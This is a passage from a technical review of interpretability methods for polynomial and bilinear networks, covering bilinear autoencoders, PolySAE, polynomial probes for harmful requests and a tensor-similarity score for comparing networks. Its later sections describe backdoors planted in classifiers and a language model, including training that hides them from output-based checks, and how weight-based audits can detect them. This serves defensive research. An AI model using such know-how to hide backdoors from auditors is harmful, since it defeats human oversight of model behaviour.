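Larger polynomial networks suggest that this gap isn't inevitable. In *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023) matched ResNet, a standard convolutional network, on six benchmarks and found that strong regularisation was critical. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (2024) introduces another image model without activation functions, but leaves open which polynomials the model can express.

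The strongest results come from Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*. They replaced the activation functions in modern image models with elementwise products and trained networks of just under 200 layers. The main obstacle was instability, because multiplying large numbers gives even larger ones, and this growth compounds from layer to layer. They controlled it by scaling down what each layer adds to the running total and by giving groups of layers extra connections to earlier ones.

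On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, their convolutional model with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a similar model with activation functions. Their largest model with attention and its counterpart with activation functions both reached 85.2%. Adding activation functions to their networks lowered accuracy.

Most of these models aren't strictly polynomial, because they rescale their activations by dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. A version of the 26-million-parameter model without these divisions reached 82.7%, 1.2 points lower than the version with them. Anyone who wants an exact weight tensor would have to accept that loss.

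Wang and colleagues didn't try to interpret the weights. ODT's error bound would help little at this depth, because a stack of 100 bilinear layers unfolds into a tree with about $2.5\times10^{30}$ bonds. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the share dropped at each bond would have to be far smaller than a computer's usual rounding error.

### Which hidden layers are there to find?

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that we can often flatten several layers into one or spread one over several, so layer boundaries need not match meaningful steps. Methods that simplify each layer separately miss patterns that span layers. Methods that only preserve the behaviour of the whole network can find such patterns, but their parts may no longer correspond to anything in the original. ODT falls between the two, because it measures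 importance across the whole network but keeps the original layers. Before truncation, it only changes the basis at each bond.

Both 2026 papers that Dooms co-authored build on the $\chi$-net work, but neither develops its truncation method further. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reuse the Gram matrices to compare models, and Gauderis and colleagues cite the $\chi$-net as an early sign that tensor networks could make explanations measurable at scale.

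*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies when a polynomial network's function determines its hidden neurons. These networks raise each neuron's input to a fixed power. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the function if the next layer compensates. Apart from such changes, if no layer is wider than the one before it, then under mild conditions and for almost all weights, only finitely many settings of the weights compute the same function. The proof reduces the question to pairs of neighbouring layers, where uniqueness results for the CP decomposition apply.

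One output isn't enough to identify the two overlapping strokes $a$ and $b$ from the discussion of single layers. But if there are two outputs, each a weighted sum of $(a\cdot x)^2$ and $(b\cdot x)^2$, and neither is a multiple of the other, then $a$ and $b$ are unique up to order and scale, even though they aren't perpendicular. ODT would not find them, because it always returns perpendicular directions. The theorem for deep networks doesn't carry over directly to $\chi$-nets, whose neurons multiply two different weighted sums instead of squaring one.

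## What do polynomial methods find inside language models?

We know what each of a digit classifier's ten outputs means, so it is clear which interaction matrices to look at, but a middle layer of a language model has no such labels. Researchers have dealt with this by combining polynomials with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose latents supply candidate meanings, or by training small polynomial classifiers for a known purpose. The clearest result is a circuit for the word "not" in a small bilinear transformer. Methods for ordinary language models have found many suggestive patterns, but little evidence that the models use them.

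### A circuit for "not"

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* trains a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers on TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple language. The model has about 33 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. The paper also trains SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers. Each SAE has 2,048 latents, of which 30 are active at a time.

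Two output latents in layer 4 are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which the team calls not-good, makes "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. The other, not-bad, makes "bad", "hurt" and "sad" more likely. The two point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

Rewriting the layer's tensor in terms of SAE latents shows that the strongest interactions activating not-good pair a latent for a negation word with a latent that makes negative words more likely. Neither kind interacts noticeably with itself, so both have to be active. If the story so far makes "sad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer raises the probability of "good" instead.

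The interaction matrix for not-good has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. One positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size are the signature of an AND gate. To see how close this is to a pure product, let $n$ be the amount of negation in the input and $b$ the amount of negative sentiment. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and that the eigenvectors are exactly their sum and difference, rescaled to length one. The two terms then add up to

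$$0.31\,(n+b)^2-0.33\,(n-b)^2=1.28\,nb-0.02\,(n^2+b^2).$$

Only the product matters here. If the story made a positive word likely, $b$ is negative and so is the product, which suppresses not-good and favours not-bad.

The two eigenvector terms only approximate the real circuit. On tokens where not-good is active, its strength has a correlation of 0.66 with the sum of the two terms, or about 44% of the variance. For large activations, the correlation is 0.76. The team says it picked this circuit by hand, so other circuits may be harder to read.

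### How many eigenvectors does a latent need?

A wider test covered the output latents of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, in each of three bilinear transformers. One was the TinyStories model. The other two had 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on web pages. With a single eigenvector, the average correlation with a latent's activation was about 0.65. With two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most latents. The low correlations were mostly for latents that were only weakly active.

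These correlations use only tokens on which the latent is active. They show that a few eigenvectors predict how strongly a latent activates, but not that the eigenvectors predict when it is inactive. The team excluded tokens on which the latent is inactive because noise dominates there and generally lowers the correlations.

The result also depends heavily on the SAE. In the largest of the three models, the team trained five SAEs on the output of the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and again used two eigenvectors per latent:

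| Training time of the SAE (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All five cases used the same language model weights and differed only in the output directions, but that was enough to change whether the layer looked simple. More training gave simpler interaction matrices, which is encouraging. But the reconstruction error hardly changed, so someone who judged the SAEs by it would not have noticed the difference.

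Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors list this dependence on SAEs, and therefore on data, as a limitation. An SAE trained on text that never triggers some behaviour may have no latent for it, and the interaction matrices would then not help locate it.

### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

Few language models have bilinear layers. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, moved the multiplication into the autoencoder, so the approach can be used on any model's activations.

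Their motivation is that an ordinary SAE latent responds to one direction, whereas some concepts seem to occupy a curve or surface, known as a manifold. If a model arranges years in a circle, for example, an SAE has to cover the circle with several separate latents. A quadratic latent can cover it with one. For an activation vector $x$, its value is

$$z_i=x^\top W_i\,x,$$

where $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix, just like the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer.

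The autoencoder reconstructs not $x$ but the table $X=xx^\top$, which holds the product of every pair of components of $x$. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the same matrices, $\hat X=\sum_i z_iW_i$. For a vector with 1,024 components, $X$ has 1,048,576 entries, so even 8,192 latents are a compressed representation of it.

Storing such a table for every token would be far too expensive. Fortunately, the squared error expands into

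$$\lVert\hat X-X\rVert^2=\sum_{ij}K_{ij}\,z_iz_j-2\sum_iz_i^2+\lVert x\rVert^4,$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the sum of the entrywise products of $W_i$ and $W_j$. None of these terms requires the full table. Training also penalises latents that are about equally active on all tokens, which favours latents that respond to a few tokens and stay near a fixed value on the rest.

### Slabs, ellipsoids and hyperboloids

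The eigenvalues of $W_i$ determine the shape of the region in which a latent is strongly active. With one non-zero eigenvalue, the latent is the square of a single weighted sum, and the points where it equals a given value form two parallel planes with a slab between them. Two or more positive eigenvalues turn this boundary into an ellipsoid, and a mixture of signs gives a hyperboloid. (In directions that the latent ignores, the shape simply continues unchanged.)

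Dooms and colleagues, who developed the method further in May 2026, describe the sum of two squares as a detector for two directions occurring together. This is true only if neither square can exceed the detection threshold on its own. With a threshold of 1.5, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ detects $(1,1)$ and rejects $(1,0)$, but it also detects $(1.3,0)$, where only one direction is present.

They also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones. For random unit vectors with 1,024 components and a threshold of ½, they estimate that a squared latent is active about $10^{56}$ times less often. Most of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. A squared latent is active when $(w\cdot x)^2>\tfrac12$, which means $w\cdot x$ must be above 0.71 or below −0.71, whereas a linear latent is active when $w\cdot x$ exceeds 0.5. If both had to reach the same value of $w\cdot x$, the squared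 latent would be active twice as often, because $w\cdot x$ could have either sign.

### Three versions, tested on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions of the autoencoder, which differ in how freely a latent can combine squares:

- **Atomic.** Each latent is a single square. (Their code allows a product of two different weighted sums, which can have two non-zero eigenvalues.)
- **Composite.** All latents draw on a shared pool of 16,384 such terms, and only 0.1% of the possible links between latents and terms are non-zero. That is about 16 terms per latent on average, though training can distribute them unevenly.
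- **Unrestricted.** Every latent can use every term in the pool.

They trained all three versions on even-numbered layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The unrestricted version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic one. We would expect roughly this order, since the atomic version is a special case of the composite, which is a special case of the unrestricted one. Tests on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, gave similar results, though the errors on Llama were much higher because its vectors are twice as long and the number of latents stayed the same.

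In most layers, the bilinear autoencoders also had lower errors than an ordinary SAE with 32 active latents. This comparison requires a conversion, because the SAE reconstructs $x$ and not $xx^\top$. If the SAE's squared error is $s$ and both $x$ and its reconstruction have length one, the error on $xx^\top$ is $2s-\tfrac12s^2$, or roughly double. Even after this conversion, the two aren't equally constrained, because the SAE sets all but 32 latents to exactly zero, while a bilinear autoencoder can use small values of all 8,192.

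In layer 18, five dimensions capture most composite latents well, but a long tail of latents needs more. In the unrestricted version, most latents use all the available dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless training requires it. The low rank of the composite latents is therefore partly a product of the limit on links. Simple shapes still give a useful and fairly accurate description of the activations, but other descriptions fit better.

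### What the latents respond to

An online viewer shows all 8,192 composite latents for layer 18. One is active on references to the United States and has a small cluster for each token in "U.S.". In another, mentions of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A third separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next, although the model hasn't yet processed that word.

These are selected examples. In the earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates from a smaller Qwen model and published the most interesting. They found that most concepts were mainly linear, but roughly half also had some curved or clustered structure. Their best cases include an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

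Like a bilinear layer without added constants, the autoencoder responds identically to $x$ and $-x$. In the TinyStories model, not-good and not-bad point in almost opposite directions, and squaring the component along that line would give the same response to both. A single latent can also respond to unrelated concepts. One of the unselected examples that Dooms and Gauderis show responds to "world" and "global" at one end and to "believe" and "think" at the other, and they suspect that the two groups merely share a subspace. Some sign information remains, because the product of two activation components still shows whether their signs agree. If one component is always positive, multiplying by it recovers the sign of the others.

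As described earlier, individual latents vary between autoencoders much more than the space they span. In the 2025 paper, changing only the random starting weights left the overall reconstruction more than 99% the same. Individual latents scored between 0.5 and 0.6 across autoencoders with different penalties. But an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 because its latents overlap, so overlap accounts for some of the apparent disagreement on this measure.

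Neither paper tests whether the language model uses these shapes. A circle of years in the activations might affect what the model writes about dates, or later layers might read a few directions separately without using its curvature. Both papers leave to future work experiments such as removing a latent's contribution from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change as expected.

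### PolySAE: multiplying the latents

An ordinary SAE adds up the contributions of its latents. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue that adding them up can't capture meanings that arise from a combination. Their example is "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE must either give the company its own latent or treat it as two concepts that happen to occur together.

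PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, so each latent still responds to one direction in the activations. The change is in the decoder, which reconstructs $x$ from the latents $z$ as

$$\hat x=b+Az+\lambda_2\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_r\,(u_r\cdot z)^2+\lambda_3\sum_{r=1}^{R}d_r\,(u_r\cdot z)^3 .$$

The first two terms are an ordinary SAE. The squares add a contribution for each pair of active latents, and the cubes add one for each triple. PolySAE multiplies latents, which are easier to label than the activation vector components that a bilinear autoencoder multiplies.

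With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs. Storing a separate vector for each would be impractical, so the sums above are CP decompositions with few terms. $R$ is 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models, and the vectors $u_r$ are perpendicular to one another. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add only about 3% to the number of parameters, but all 134 million pairs share 64 vectors $c_r$, so every pairwise correction lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space.

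Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs on four language models, the largest with 2 billion parameters, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. In the twelve comparisons with ordinary SAEs, the PolySAEs' reconstruction error was higher in seven, lower in three and the same in two. The differences were mostly small. If the activations contained many combinations that a sum can't express, we would expect the additional terms to lower the error.

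PolySAE's improvement was in classifying text. The researchers picked the single latent that best separated two classes of text, such as speeches in different languages or news stories on different topics, and measured how well it classified new examples. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. PolySAE's latents scored about 8 points higher on average, with a gain of about 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3 on the largest model, Gemma 2.

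This advantage is in how well a single latent matches a label. When the classifier could use five latents, ordinary SAEs usually improved more than PolySAE did. If we add the reported gains to the original scores, PolySAE's average lead shrinks to between 5 and 6 points and nearly disappears on Gemma 2. With one of the three sparsity methods on that model, the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead.

### Do the interaction terms capture meaning?

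The classification scores use only the latents, so they can't show what the interaction terms do. To study those terms, Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of each pair's interaction from the decoder's weights and compared it with how often the two latents were active together. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 when they used the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents as the measure of strength.

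The low correlation rules out the explanation that PolySAE only learns which latents are often active together. It doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, since random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The high correlation for the ordinary SAE isn't surprising, because covariance is computed from joint activity.

Of about 50 million pairs of frequently active latents, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated 70,000 of these interactions and gave 8,550 of them, or 12%, a score above 0.9. Besides "star" and "coffee", the published pairs include "genetic" with "mod", as in "genetically-modified", and a latent for administration with one for the ending "-ers", as in "administrators".

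The rating prompt contained words typical of each latent and sentences in which both were active, and the task was to judge whether the sentences matched the combined concept. The prompt contained no information about the vector that the interaction term adds to the reconstruction, so two latents that are active together in "Starbucks" would pass regardless of what the decoder did with their product. A better test would compare strongly and weakly interacting pairs that are active together equally often.

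A steering experiment has a similar gap. For each of 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of its two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the target word became more likely. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 continued a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas with an ordinary SAE's directions it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline". The target word moved up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases and down in 3, and PolySAE beat the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts.

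The paper's abstract attributes this to the learned interaction directions, but the vectors in the experiment come from the linear part of the decoder. The experiment is good evidence that PolySAE learns useful linear directions. Testing the interaction terms would require adding the vector for the product and checking whether it produces the combined concept better than the two linear directions do.

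### Polynomial probes

When we know in advance what to look for, we don't need an autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something specific from a model's activations. Most probes are linear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added higher-degree terms in a symmetric CP format:

$$s(x)=w_0+w\cdot x+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}\cdot x)^k .$$

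They train the linear part first, freeze it, add the quadratic terms, freeze those, and so on up to degree 5. Each shorter version of the polynomial therefore also works as a probe. A monitoring system can stop at the linear part when the answer is clear and compute further terms only for doubtful cases. In their tests, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using little more compute than a linear probe.

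The task was to recognise harmful requests, many of them written to evade detection. The vector $x$ was the average of the residual stream over all tokens in the request. On about 1,700 test prompts, the F1 scores (in percent) were:

| Language model | Linear | Bilinear | ReLU network | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
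| gpt-oss, 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe by an average of 0.9 points, but the gain on Qwen3 is close to zero. Gains this small could partly reflect the choice of test prompts. Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% for some models and categories of harmful request. The comparison with the ReLU network matters more for interpretability, because the polynomial performs as well or slightly better with about the same number of parameters and, unlike the ReLU network, can be split exactly into contributions from groups of components.

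For a pair of components $i$ and $j$, the quadratic part contributes $2\sum_r\lambda_{2r}\,u_{2r,i}\,u_{2r,j}\,x_ix_j$. Oldfield and colleagues calculated these contributions for a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb. The score up to degree 2 was 18.11, far on the harmful side, but the largest pairs contributed only 0.005 each. The vector has more than 4,900 components, and so more than 12 million pairs. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations are dense and lack obvious meaning. The attribution also explains the probe's decision, not the language model's, because the model never computes the score.

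One suggestion is to apply polynomials to SAE latents instead of raw components. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives some support to the idea of multiplying quantities that already have a meaning, using a task that depended on combining information about a subject and a verb. A quadratic classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% with nine inputs built from the scores of simpler probes for grammatical number, while a bilinear probe on the raw activations reached 73.0% with 3,072 inputs. However, the comparison favours the quadratic classifier because the simpler probes had already learned grammatical number from labelled examples.

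## Can two networks be shown to compute the same function from their weights?

The methods so far describe one network at a time, but people often need to compare two, for instance to check that a simplified copy still does what the original does or that fine-tuning added nothing unwanted. If both networks have a single bilinear layer, a short calculation on their weights shows whether they compute the same function. With more layers, the practical version of this calculation can prove that two networks compute the same function, but it can also give a low score when they do.

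### Why outputs and raw weights both mislead

The obvious test is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, notes that this kind of black-box testing finds a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

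Rare failures are a problem even without an attacker. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They forecast such failures from how close each tested query comes to causing one. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), such forecasts can be wrong when the model later receives a rare type of input that the test set lacks.

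Comparing the weights number by number can miss that two networks compute the same function, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not the function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of such reorderings at no less than the product of the factorials of the layer widths, which is about $10^{507}$ for one layer of 256 neurons.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) encountered both problems in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a language model with 4 billion parameters and compared each modified model with the original. Methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text failed when training had also penalised the model for behaving differently on such text. Methods that compare weights failed after the hidden neurons were reordered, and no single method worked in both cases.

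### Where a ReLU network can hide a difference

There is probably no fast general test for ordinary networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution.

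The proof turns a formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except in tiny boxes around the formula's solutions, so checking whether the network always outputs zero means finding out whether the formula has a solution. The construction works because ReLU can be zero over a whole region without being zero everywhere. A polynomial that is zero over a whole region must be zero everywhere, so two different polynomial models disagree on almost every input. In exact arithmetic, one random input would be enough to distinguish them.

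But any fine-tuning changes the function at least slightly, so we usually want to know by how much. The difference may be too small to notice on most inputs.

Some related tools solve easier problems. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that proves, in under six minutes, that two implementations of a language model with 12 billion parameters agree. This catches mistakes in the code but not a backdoor in the weights. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares ReLU networks by recording which neurons are active on sampled inputs. The comparison allows for reordered and rescaled neurons, but the result again depends on the sample.

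### A similarity score for polynomials

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, published in May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, a score for polynomial models. It relies on a correspondence between polynomials and symmetric tensors. A bilinear layer's output depends only on the symmetric part of its interaction matrix, and the same holds at higher degrees. For instance, the coefficient of $6x_1x_2x_3$ could go in any of six entries of a three-index tensor, one for each order of the indices. Averaging over all orders puts a 1 in each of them.

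After this averaging, two models have the same tensor exactly when they compute the same polynomial. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same correspondence for networks whose activation functions are powers.

We can then compare two models as we would compare two vectors, with a cosine:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\langle f,g\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle f,f\rangle\,\langle g,g\rangle}} .$$

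The score lies between $-1$ and 1, and it is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define the inner product $\langle f,g\rangle$ as the average of $f(x)\,g(x)$, or of the dot product if there are several outputs, when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. This average can be computed from the weights without sampling.

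For quadratic functions $f(x)=x^\top Ax$ and $g(x)=x^\top Bx$ with symmetric matrices, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]=\sum_{ijkl}A_{ij}B_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_kx_l].$$

A result called Isserlis' theorem says that the last factor equals the number of ways to split the four indices into two pairs with equal members. There are three possible pairings:

- Pairing $i$ with $j$ and $k$ with $l$ contributes $\sum_iA_{ii}\sum_kB_{kk}$, the product of the two traces.
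- Pairing $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$ contributes $\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}$, which is $\mathrm{tr}(AB)$.
- Pairing $i$ with $l$ and $j$ with $k$ contributes $\mathrm{tr}(AB)$ again.

So the inner product is

$$\langle f,g\rangle=\mathrm{tr}A\,\mathrm{tr}B+2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB).$$

Higher degrees involve more pairings but no new idea.

### A worked example: one function, two sets of weights

Suppose one network has a single neuron that computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Another has two neurons that compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and it subtracts the second from the first. The two networks compute the same function, but their weights look quite different.

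We can compare the weights directly by adding an unused second neuron to the first network, so that both networks have the same shape, and taking the cosine between the two full lists of weights. The cosine is 0.55, but it changes to $-0.18$ if we swap the second network's two neurons.

The matrix of the first network becomes diagonal when we symmetrise it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

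The second network has the same matrix. Its trace is 0 and the trace of its square is 2, so all three inner products are $0+2\cdot2=4$, and the similarity, which does not depend on the order of the neurons, is $4/\sqrt{4\cdot4}=1$.

### Going through the layers

For stacked layers, the full tensor is too large to write down. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead start at the input and work up through the layers with a small matrix $G$. Its entry $G_{ab}$ is the inner product between component $a$ of the first network's hidden vector and component $b$ of the second's. At the input, $G$ is the identity.

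Let neuron $p$ of the first network multiply the weighted sums given by $l_p$ and $r_p$, and let neuron $q$ of the second do the same with $l'_q$ and $r'_q$. The inner product of the two neurons is

$$E_{pq}=(l_p^\top Gl'_q)(r_p^\top Gr'_q)+(l_p^\top Gr'_q)(r_p^\top Gl'_q).$$

There are two terms because each factor of one neuron can pair with either factor of the other. Multiplying $E$ by the two output matrices gives the next layer's $G = DED'^\top$. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$ is the inner product of the two networks. Each layer takes only a few matrix multiplications.

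In our example, the first network's neuron has an inner product of 2 with the neuron for $x_1^2$ and $-2$ with the neuron for $x_2^2$. The output weights are 1 and $-1$, so the total is 4, as before.

Unlike the theory, this procedure leaves out the traces, so it computes only the $2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB)$ part of the Gaussian average. For a single layer, both versions give a similarity of 1 exactly when the functions match up to scale, but values below 1 don't mean the same thing. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, the full formula gives $\tfrac13$, because both functions are never negative, while the procedure gives 0.

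The other, more important difference is that the procedure symmetrises each layer separately instead of the whole tensor. For the two networks from earlier that compute $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, $G$ is therefore zero after one layer and the final similarity is 0, even though the functions are identical. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks are equal up to scale, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a score that stays the same however a network distributes a mechanism over its layers, and the layer-by-layer version doesn't achieve this.

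### Forgetting a digit and learning to add

Three of their four experiments use a single bilinear layer, where this problem doesn't arise. In one, they trained a classifier on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit per stage. Once all ten digits were included, they continued training on the same data as a control, then removed the 9s, then put them back. Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data.

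Across checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from all the stages, tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without. Comparisons using the raw weights or centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between outputs, showed the change much less clearly. The separation was sharpest for the slice of the tensor that determines the score for 9. After the 9s were removed, this slice resembled the slices from before the network was trained on any 9s, and had almost nothing in common with those from the stages that included 9s.

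They also trained a second network from a different random start and measured the change in its weight tensor after it learned the 9s. They used this change as a template for knowing the digit 9. The first network's similarity to the template dropped when the 9s were removed and recovered when they returned. This is a stronger result than one from comparing checkpoints of a single run, because neurons in separately trained networks have no common order.

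Another experiment trained a network on addition modulo 113, where it must add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, and much later its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to perfect, a pattern known as grokking. Networks are known to solve this task with sine waves of a few frequencies. Tensor similarity grouped the checkpoints into three blocks: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept changing after accuracy was perfect. The frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also stopped falling.

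### A planted trigger

In the experiment closest to a security check, an SVHN classifier acquired a backdoor through further training in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9s, but its accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary testing did not reveal the attack.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured how clearly each method separates the checkpoints from before and after the attack. They took the average similarity of checkpoints on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity of checkpoints on opposite sides:

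| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs show the attack most clearly, but only to someone who already has the trigger. Without the trigger, the slice for 9 gives the clearest signal. An auditor wouldn't know which digit's slice to look at, but could calculate all ten.

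Tensor similarity does only modestly better than comparing raw weights, probably because all the checkpoints come from the same training run, which doesn't shuffle the neurons. An attacker who shuffled them would disrupt the raw-weight comparison but leave tensor similarity unchanged.

It is harder to judge whether 0.24 is cause for alarm, because harmless training also changes the tensor, as the added digits did in the forgetting experiment. Petrowitsch and colleagues addressed this by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections also appeared in the controls. A comparable control here would be a classifier trained on images that contain the diamond but have their correct labels.

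### A small language model

In the fourth experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tracked a transformer with 2.9 million parameters during training. It has two attention layers with nothing between them and uses bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of two sets of scores. They trained it on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, and saved 101 checkpoints.

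How well the model predicted common short sequences of tokens also kept changing through most of training. Four other measures of similarity separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, but tensor similarity divided the later ones into blocks with sharp transitions between them. Nobody has worked out what the model learned at each transition, so we can't yet tell whether the blocks correspond to new abilities.

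One of the four other measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. In theory, tensor similarity is the exact value of such a comparison, so the two should look alike. The paper doesn't explain why they don't. Possible reasons include the missing traces, the layer-by-layer symmetrisation, and the scale of the Gaussian inputs, which the team matched to that of the model's real inputs. Until someone finds the cause, it isn't clear that the additional blocks reflect changes in the function.

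### What a high score guarantees

A score of exactly 1 means that the two networks' outputs match on every possible input, except for a possible difference in scale. That difference affects how confident a classifier is but not which label it ranks first.

A score close to 1 means that two functions differ little on average, but they can differ far more on a particular input. If we scale both functions so that their mean square is 1, the mean squared difference between them is $2(1-\mathrm{sim})$. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, adds up the squares of half of them and subtracts the squares of the other half. On Gaussian inputs, the output is typically about 45 in size. Now add one neuron that sums 100 of the inputs, 50 from each half, divides by 10 and squares the result. It usually contributes about 1. When all 100 of those inputs equal 1, it contributes 100, more than twice the typical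 output. Random Gaussian inputs produce a sum that large with a probability below $10^{-23}$, and the similarity between the networks with and without the neuron is 0.999.

For a single layer, the same matrices do provide a worst-case bound. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A-B$ in absolute value, then

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le|\lambda|\,\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

In this example, $A-B$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector marks exactly the 100 inputs that form the trigger. An auditor would learn much more from this decomposition than from the score. Finding the largest difference is NP-hard in general for networks with two or more layers.

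Researchers who verify ReLU networks look for guarantees that hold even in the worst case. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, consider two: that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount, or that both networks always choose the same label. Checking either one is coNP-complete, even for a limited region of inputs. Their tool can still prove such guarantees for some pairs of small networks, such as a particle-jet classifier and its pruned copy. Tensor similarity takes much less computation but guarantees less.

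Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say that their score verifies whether two networks "execute identical internal logic". The correspondence between polynomials and symmetric tensors doesn't support this, because it shows only whether two networks compute the same function. The two networks in the worked example have a similarity of 1, but one multiplies a sum by a difference and the other subtracts two squares. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) answer a separate question for shallow networks with polynomial activation functions, which is how much the weights can vary without changing the function.

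### The Gaussian is also a choice of data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the score data-free. It uses no dataset, but it assumes a distribution in which every input varies independently around zero. Real images don't follow this distribution. If two classifiers differ only in their weights for a corner pixel that is always black, they behave identically on every real image, yet their similarity is below 1. For the same reason, a trigger in that corner can affect the score.

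In the addition task, every input is 0 or 1, so $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ are always equal. Two networks could therefore be different polynomials and still give the same answer to all 12,769 problems.

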